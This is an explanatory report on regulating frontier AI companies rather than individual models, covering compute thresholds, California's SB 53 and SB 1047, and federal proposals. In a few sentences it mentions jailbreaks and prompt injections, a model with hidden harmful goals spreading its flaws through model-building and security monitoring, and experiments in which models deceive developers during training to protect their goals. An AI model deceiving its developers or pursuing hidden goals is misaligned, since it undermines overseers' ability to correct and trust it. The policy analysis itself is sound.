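# Entity-based versus product-based regulation of frontier AI developers

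## What does it mean to regulate an AI company instead of its models?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Few companies can build them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Lawmakers worry about severe harms from these systems, such as expert help with a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control.

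A government that wants to limit those risks has to decide what its rules should apply to. Product-based regulation applies rules to each product, so every new model has to meet some standard or pass some review. When the product is an AI model, this is usually called model-based regulation. Entity-based regulation applies rules to a company or other organization, which the law calls an "entity", because of what it is or does. Those rules can cover everything the company trains, stores and runs.

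The United States has no federal statute for frontier AI, either entity-based or product-based. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. California enacted a binding law, SB 53, in September 2025, and by December 2026 members of Congress were circulating several rival proposals. Most of these texts combine entity-based and product-based rules.

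### Drugs and banks

American law has long regulated some industries by product and others by company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines one at a time, so a company with one approved drug must still submit evidence for the next. A bank, by contrast, needs a charter to operate, and supervisors examine the whole firm for as long as it stays in business, but it doesn't need government approval for each loan. Larger banks also face stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, notes that US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

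Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banks and drugmakers are regulated differently because their risks arise at different times. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so customers depend on how the firm behaves from day to day. A medicine that has left the factory usually can't become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. They think frontier AI is more like banking. A widely used AI system faces changing attacks, including jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, and prompt injections, in which text on a web page tricks an AI agent into acting against its user. The developer usually has to monitor for these attacks. Problems can also spread inside the firm. If a developer uses a model with hidden harmful goals to build new models or monitor its own security, the problem spreads to systems that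 a review of the original model would not have covered.

The comparison with drugs and banks is good but imperfect. The FDA also regulates drug companies by inspecting their factories, since a careless manufacturer can spoil a new batch of a drug approved years ago. And some AI models are more like a shipped drug than a bank account. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. It cannot recall or repair those copies, however well it runs its business, so a check before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on the company's servers.

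### Training compute and the frontier model

Any law on frontier AI needs to specify which models it covers. After running a series of expert workshops in 2023, Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of "frontier": the most advanced models at any given time, or every model above a certain level of risk. The second definition would eventually cover models far behind the best ones. Toner and Fist thought the first was more workable, because frontier regulation is largely meant to let governments see what is coming.

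*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier by performance, including general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the computation needed for training before it starts, but learns a model's test results only once the model exists. Legislators have therefore mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model.

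Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers give the model an enormous body of text, close to the entire internet, and it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Once the model is in use, every answer requires further computation, called inference compute. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the same model often does better with more inference compute.

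The figure of 10^26 training operations recurs in US texts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, used it as a provisional threshold for reporting duties, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than that number. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", though they can also designate models below it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* noted in 2024 that a training run above 10^26 operations would cost more than 100 million dollars.

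The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper mistakenly gives it once as operations "per second" when describing SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's wording counts operations and contains no unit of time. The mistake is easy to make because the executive order also had a speed threshold, which, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), applied to computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

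Definitions of training compute also differ. SB 53 includes compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan limit the term to compute used before post-training, so the same model can have a smaller figure under their definition than under California's. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the compute thresholds in force or under discussion and found that they exclude inference compute.

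### Rules on use

Legislators can also regulate particular uses of AI rather than developers or models. Whiteford's *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments* (2026), a law firm's guide to state legislation, gives the example of a model that summarizes internal meetings. This raises ordinary questions of privacy and contract, but the legal analysis changes when a company connects the same model to a hiring score. Defenders of use-based regulation like it because developers can experiment without licences or technical standards, but it suits some frontier risks badly. If a model develops a tendency during training to deceive people, a business that later buys access to it will have little ability to notice and may itself be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules on use are lighter. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments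 from developers, distributors and many business users. By their reading, it could have applied to an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

### Trigger, duties and permission

People who argue about whether to regulate the company or the model are often arguing about different parts of a law. One part is the trigger, the test that decides who or what the law covers. Another is the duties that follow from coverage. A third is any requirement to get official approval before going ahead, which could apply to the company or to each release. A legislature can set each part at the level of the company or the model, independently of the others.

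Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal mainly concerns what should trigger regulation. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than one billion dollars on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They say the duties should often concern a developer's procedures and activities, and they give examples of failures that no rule about models would catch, such as a firm that guards a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or one that fails to vet new staff who then sabotage its safety systems. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. An entity-based law could therefore be strict, although entity-based and light regulation are often associated in the debate.

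California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. According to its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to a company once it starts training a frontier model, which is a model-based trigger, but the company's obligations depend on its revenue. A large frontier developer, one whose annual revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeds 500 million dollars, must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework is a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks across the company's frontier models, and it also covers internal governance and the security of unreleased models. Developers must also publish a report for each new frontier model. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists the split by revenue among the amendments to the bill, with a less stringent report for developers below the threshold.

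Three imaginary companies illustrate how California's rules apply. A company with two billion dollars in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has all the duties. A start-up with 100 million dollars in revenue and an equally large model must provide a short report at each release and give notice of serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. A rich company that keeps all its models below 10^26 has none of these duties, even if it spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover it. They regard combining a model-based trigger with company-level duties, as California does, as a possible intermediate step towards their own design, but one with some of the usual weaknesses of model-based triggers.

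Two federal proposals combine the parts differently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out its terms. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework called the National AI Charter Act, which is not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that she modelled its licences on the oversight of national banks.

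| Scheme | Trigger | Main duties | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | A new drug | Evidence about that drug | For each drug |
| US bank regulation | Being a bank; heavier rules from 250 billion dollars in assets | Supervision of the whole firm | A charter for the company |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | A company-wide safety framework and a report on each new model | None |
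| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models, plus either 500 million dollars a year in AI revenue or one billion in AI research spending | Model tests and reports; safety plans and outside reviews of the developer | None in advance; the Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt a model |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Being an "AI company", a term it does not define | Board seats for labour and public-interest representatives; quarterly safety certifications by executives | A charter for the company and approval of each high-risk system |

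Jayapal's framework would require permission both for the company, as with a bank, and for its high-risk systems, as with a drug. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth a billion dollars or more, a new federal authority would charter smaller companies, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. A chartered company would still have to demonstrate the safety of each high-risk system in a government testing facility before releasing it.

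Permission also varies in strength and timing. Toner and Fist discuss a mild form, a registry in which a developer would have to file information about a large model before anyone could legally sell or use it, much as a corporation registers with a state to do business there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a much stronger version that applies before training begins. It uses a compute threshold to identify risky systems and allows only developers who submit to oversight to train them. That proposal combines a trigger based on the model with a permission that belongs to the company.

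The bills before Congress concentrate on the release of models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug makers must before selling a new drug. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks, but it would also let the Commerce Secretary block the release of an individual model if it seems unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. None of them would let a company earn the right to release models without a separate check on each.

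The closest test of that last idea comes from medical software. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA ran its Software Precertification pilot with working companies, in which it attempted to certify software makers instead of reviewing each of their products. The FDA's review process was designed for products that stay fixed, but software makers change their products all the time. Supporters of company-level rules see the same problem in AI.

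## Do rules tied to individual models fall behind fast development?

The case for regulating AI companies depends heavily on the claim that AI models change too quickly for a law to keep identifying the dangerous ones by their technical features. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue this in detail. Their main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

The bill would have made developers of very large models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose breach of these duties caused such harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to the bill's trigger, which depended on how much compute went into training a model. They mostly leave aside whether the duties themselves were good.

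### How SB 1047 chose its models

The definition of a "covered model" changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, which the Institute for Law & AI compares with the final text, covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to do as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. The second test dealt with this known weakness of compute thresholds.

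After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost threshold. The final text covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars at average cloud prices. From January 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute.

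The May text would have covered powerful models that needed little compute, while the final text would have exempted cheap models that used a lot of it. That exemption matters because computing keeps getting cheaper. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost 100 million dollars in 2024 would cost about 50 million in 2026. Estimates of what a 10^26 run cost in 2024 also differed. The Institute for Law & AI put it above 100 million dollars, in which case the price test would at first have exempted no models. Heim and Koessler, assuming cheap chip rental, put it at 70 million, which would have left a model just over 10^26 outside the bill.

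Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the threshold was higher than the training compute of any known model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a bad proxy for risk, though they accept rough proxies in general because the law relies on them all the time. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute, call it a crude proxy. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each of these relationships is only approximate.

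### Reasoning models and small models

The link between training compute and ability weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1 appeared shortly after the veto of SB 1047, but only the full version did, in December. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates o1-mini to 12 September, and o1-preview came out the same day. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The earlier release slightly helps Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, because reasoning models were already on the market while Newsom was considering the bill.

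Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, while people disagree about o1 itself. The evidence on the models' size is indirect. A Microsoft research paper put o1-preview at about 300 billion parameters and o1-mini at about 100 billion, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that these figures may be wrong. The small models still performed very well, and a few months later OpenAI released o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2024.

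Inference compute makes the problem worse, because training compute thresholds don't account for the ability a model gains from longer thinking. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute on each request can match one trained with about 100 times more compute. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs about 10^11 operations per request. With 10^14 per request, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26. Beyond this the gains usually level off, though they continue for longer in mathematics and coding. Expense limits the use of this method to avoid regulation, since each answer becomes a thousand times more expensive. That would matter a great deal to a company serving millions of people, but much less to someone who needs a few good answers to a dangerous question.

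Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that developers can run many small models together. Anthropic has described a research system in which several agents work on parts of a task in parallel. A per-model threshold would assess a hundred small models separately, even if they worked as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a system is less dangerous than one large model. They offer no measurements, so this is a reason to doubt per-model thresholds, not proof that small models working together are as dangerous as a large one.

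OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a better test of the general claim. Earlier numbered GPT models used about a hundred times more training compute than their predecessors. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

This happened because developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until recently, they typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The new reasoning techniques made post-training so productive that developers could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.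 OpenAI chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, because doing the same on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed.

Very large models have not always outperformed their rivals. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, did not clearly outperform its best rivals either. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning.

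However, the drop in training compute with GPT-5 may be temporary. Epoch AI thought post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the compute budget, after which developers would have to increase total compute again to keep improving their models. It guessed that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, training compute will again become a better guide to a model's ability, provided the law counts post-training. The estimate for GPT-5 also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, which is one reason to prefer a trigger based on a company's spending.

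### Adding up the operations

A compute threshold is easy to apply only if everyone agrees what to add up. Suppose that a developer builds a model in four steps:

- pretraining, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations;
- reinforcement learning, which takes 2 × 10^25;
- using an older model to write practice problems and solutions for the new one to learn from, known as synthetic data, which takes 3 × 10^25;
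- a training run that fails partway and has to restart from an earlier saved copy, which wastes 1.5 × 10^25.

These figures are invented, but the steps are ordinary. The total depends on which of them the law includes.

| What the law counts | Total operations | Against a 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10^25 | Below |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | Below |
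| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the failed run | 9.5 × 10^25 | Below |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above |
| All four | 1.25 × 10^26 | Above |

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, as in the first row. California's SB 53 clearly includes reinforcement learning, as in the second, but it's less clear whether the "original training run" includes generating data beforehand. The European Union's approach is closest to the fourth row. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph in the AI Act, says the total includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is only 10^25, so this model would be well above it on any count.

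Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above the compute threshold. On that reading, a developer could have pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25, and stayed outside the bill with a total of 1.4 × 10^26. Another developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in one run would have been covered if its costs also exceeded $100 million.

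Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise harder questions. Some future models may keep learning after release, and if all of that computation counted toward the threshold, almost any widely used model would eventually cross it. Or a developer might use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then use that design to build a small model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the small model should be covered because the first one is.

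Each of these questions has several reasonable answers, and different states may choose different ones, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another. Companies near the threshold would also have a reason to arrange their accounts to stay below it. Regulators who suspected this would have to audit training records, which would do little in itself for safety.

### When does a changed model become a new one?

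California's SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model, so somebody has to decide which models count as new. Developers usually start from an existing model, which they fine-tune, combine with others, or connect to software that lets it search the web or run programs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no general rule will separate the important changes from the trivial ones. If every adjustment counts as a new model, developers will have to file reports constantly, but if only a new pretraining run counts, they can make a model much more capable without reporting anything.

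Deciding when a product counts as new is unusually hard for AI, as a comparison with chemicals shows. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and under the Toxic Substances Control Act any chemical that isn't on the list is new. This works because a chemical has a fixed structure, whereas an AI model can change a little every week without ever being obviously different from the week before.

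Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question of what counts as a new model by having developers report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they find in anything they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a developer would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever it calls the result. Someone would still have to judge what is substantial, but they would be judging what a change does, which is what regulators care about, rather than whether the result deserves a new name.

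### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

A law could apply directly to any model with a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons, instead of relying on proxies. President Biden's 2023 executive order included a broad definition of this kind alongside its compute threshold. This approach would avoid most of the problems above because the law would apply however a model became dangerous.

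A model's abilities are difficult to measure, even after training, and researchers disagree about what to look for. Some experiments suggest that a model may deceive its developers during training to protect its existing goals, but researchers dispute how much this reveals about behaviour in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that one of the main purposes of frontier regulation is to settle such questions, so it would be a mistake to make the law's coverage depend on the answers.

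They also argue that a law like this rewards companies for not testing their models. If two developers have equally dangerous models, the one that tests thoroughly and finds that its model can help with a biological weapon becomes subject to the law, while the one that runs no such tests does not. This matters because the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't cite a developer that has avoided tests for this reason, but the incentive is clear.

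This argument is weaker if a government body can test a model itself, or can decide on other evidence that the model is covered, because the developer then gains less from ignorance. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without waiting for the developer's findings. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suspects that European regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to watch, so that the Commission can decide to cover each new OpenAI model. If so, a model-based law already depends partly on knowing which companies are important. He expects this to work less well if reasoning techniques allow many more companies to build frontier models, which would be a problem for company-based laws too.

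### The speed of change

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an Epoch AI analysis of which models held the top score on Epoch's index. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

American regulators work much more slowly. To change a rule, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them. The Institute for Law & AI says this takes between several months and several years, and that White House review adds several months for important rules. Agencies can sometimes skip steps in urgent cases, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China. But if a rule took a year to finish, the leading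 model would change about seven times in that period.

Export controls on supercomputers show how rules can fall behind technology. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An AI law could fail in the same way if its compute threshold became outdated and training compute then stopped being a useful measure. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold but not replace training compute with a different measure. Federal agencies also have less room to reinterpret old definitions since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the requirement that judges accept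 an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

Still, the count of 17 is easy to misuse, because a model can take the lead by a small margin and the index measures general ability, not danger. A compute threshold doesn't need updating each time the lead changes. The pace matters much more for duties that apply to each release, since a three-month government review would last longer than the typical model stays in the lead. The companies at the top seem to change more slowly than the models. Of the first four record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, released between September 2024 and April 2025, three came from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. That is a small sample, but it fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that facts about companies go out of date more slowly than facts about models.

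### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to find the models worth a closer look. Tests of each model's abilities would then determine which safety measures it needs.

Compute suits that role because it is easy to measure and available early. A developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^26 operations would keep 25,000 such chips busy for about 21 weeks. A run of that size has to be planned in advance, so the developer can notify the government before training begins. Cloud providers can also check the figure without seeing the model or its data.

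Using compute only to trigger notification and some tests answers several of the objections. With consequences this limited, it matters little that nobody has shown 10^26 to be a dangerous level, or that the threshold covers a few harmless models. And because a model is covered before it is tested, a developer can't escape the law by declining to run the tests.

A filter can't help with models that it lets through, and later developments have weakened this part of the defence. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Heim and Koessler also expected any change in the relationship between compute and risk to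 be gradual, but o1-preview was released within weeks. They recognised that improvements after pretraining could have as much effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They wanted to handle this by testing the finished model, but a model below the threshold would never undergo those tests.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose legal fixes for the gaps. For fine-tuning, they suggest adding its compute to the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement, which takes 14.4% more compute, and round up to 15%. The rule would count the reinforcement learning in the invented model above, since 2 × 10^25 is a third of 6 × 10^25. But the scaling law describes pretraining, and reasoning techniques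 improve a model much more per operation. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training used only a tenth as much compute as pretraining but improved the model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. The 15% rule would not count that post-training.

Another loophole is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can reach similar ability with up to ten times less compute. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and sell only the small one. Pistillo and Villalobos would cover the small model whenever the larger one is over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way. They propose similar adjustments for developers who enlarge an existing model, and for heavy use of inference compute. These fixes are sensible, but each requires regulators to find out how a developer made its model and how much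 compute the method saved, which would remove much of the simplicity that made the threshold attractive.

It may be easier to lower the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos count fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 that had trained one above 10^24. At Europe's threshold, most of the arguments about synthetic data and failed runs no longer affect whether the largest models are covered. But as computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models cross a low threshold, and regulators with few technical staff have to deal with them.

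The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, addresses some of these problems. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, its 10^26 threshold counts both the original training run and any later "substantial modification", so a developer could not stay below it by training a model in stages, as SB 1047 would have allowed. Developers would also have to publish a report when they deploy a substantially modified model, even if they kept the old name. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial. This leaves the "new model" problem unsolved but assigns it to someone with more time and expertise than Congress.

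The bill does less about small, capable models. The official could raise the compute threshold by rule, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower it, and it doesn't mention inference compute. If developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less training, the threshold would need to fall.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it decides which models get tested, a model like o1-mini would not be tested. If one large model brings the whole company under the law, its small models can be covered too, and mistakes in counting matter only for developers with no model above the threshold. There may be more such developers in future. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Ball and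 Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from outside the leading companies.

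## Which companies would be covered?

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer two clauses of sample wording for identifying the leading AI companies a law would cover. The first defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied data, where the express or foreseeable aim is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason at least as well as a typical person. The second sets the threshold at more than $1 billion spent on this work in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one.

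Because of the word "foreseeable," a company that trains a very general model can't avoid the law by declaring that it only wanted a customer-service assistant. The first clause also excludes narrow AI. A carmaker could spend $3 billion on driving software without being covered. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably be excluded too, even if it helped someone design a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems to other laws.

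Because the law counts planned spending, it covers new companies early. Suppose a laboratory opens in July and spends $125 million a month. By the end of December it has spent $750 million, which is below the threshold. But in January its planned spending for the new year is $1.5 billion, so the law covers it at once.

The calendar-year test can also end a company's duties too soon. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion in 2027 and trains a dangerous model, then spends $800 million in each of the next two years. The law still covers it in 2028 because of its 2027 spending. In 2029, both its spending the year before and its planned spending are under $1 billion, so its duties end, although the model is still on its servers and could still be stolen.

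Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording only as an illustration. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests. But Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold. This would spare small companies compliance costs that might otherwise push the market towards a few large firms, and it would let the government focus its few technical experts on the developers that matter most.

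### What each measure gets wrong

Research spending is a sensible guide because nobody has built a frontier model cheaply, but it needs accounting rules. A company that buys $6 billion of chips may spread the cost over several years in its accounts, so a law that followed the accounts would understate what it spent. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead counts money when a company pays it or becomes liable for it, however the accounts or tax returns treat it. The bill counts only amounts "attributable to" development and related work, but it does not explain how to divide the cost of chips that a company uses both to train models and to answer customers, so companies and regulators would have to argue about the split.

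The bill also counts more kinds of spending than Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause. It includes money for the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of artificial intelligence in general, so the carmaker's driving software would count towards its total. Counting security and evaluation is slightly perverse, because a company just under a threshold could cross it by hiring more people to protect its models, though at a threshold of $1 billion this will rarely determine whether a company is covered.

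A more serious weakness is that some developers get more from their spending than others. The same budget also buys more each year. If the computing that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the rate mentioned earlier, computing that costs $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $370 million in 2029. A fixed threshold would therefore cover fewer of the companies able to build a given model, unless competition pushed their budgets up as fast as prices fell.

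A trigger based only on compute spending is narrower and easier to check, since cloud companies issue invoices and chip makers keep sales records. It leaves out the price of data, as well as salaries, which are a large cost for a laboratory with many researchers. A developer that owns its chips has no invoice for a training run, so the law has to specify a price for the computing it used. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with this kind of trigger, covering developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced the spending test with one based on revenue.

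Revenue is the easiest figure to obtain, because auditors and tax authorities already check it. But a company may train a dangerous model years before it sells anything, or may never sell anything. Legislators also have to decide which revenue counts. California adds up all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by an oil company would count as large. Anthropic's draft bill counts only revenue from AI, so the same laboratory would count as small unless it spent heavily on research.

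Representative Jayapal's charter framework uses valuation, the price that investors put on a whole company, and would require companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress. This test has the advantage of covering a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sold nothing. But a private company has a clear valuation only when it raises money, and a research division inside a larger corporation has no separate valuation. Market value can also move for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026, and he returned within two weeks (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A law based on market value would need to use an average over time, or companies near the threshold would keep moving in and out of coverage.

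### Definitions in force and under discussion

Legislators usually combine a model test with a company test. The model test is the threshold of 10^26 training operations, whose weaknesses the previous section described. The company test determines which companies have the heavier duties.

| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | None | More than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development, last calendar year or planned for this one |
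| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates, for heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Utah's HB 286 (failed) | More than 10^26 operations | At least $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10^26 operations | None |
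| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, with affiliates: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, with affiliates: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending |

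Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315, which Rep. Trahan's office describes as closely related to the California and New York statutes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override parts of all three. Utah's bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

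The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has the most elaborate company test. It makes spending the main test for its two higher tiers and adds a much smaller revenue minimum. The sponsors had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

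The bill measures spending and revenue over three years, so its thresholds look higher than they are when compared with annual ones. Spending of $1 billion over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. The revenue minimum for the same tier is about $17 million a year, which a developer with one moderately successful product would exceed. The top tier requires about $3.3 billion a year in spending and $1.7 billion in revenue. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 and 2025 combined would alone have met the top tier's three-year spending requirement.

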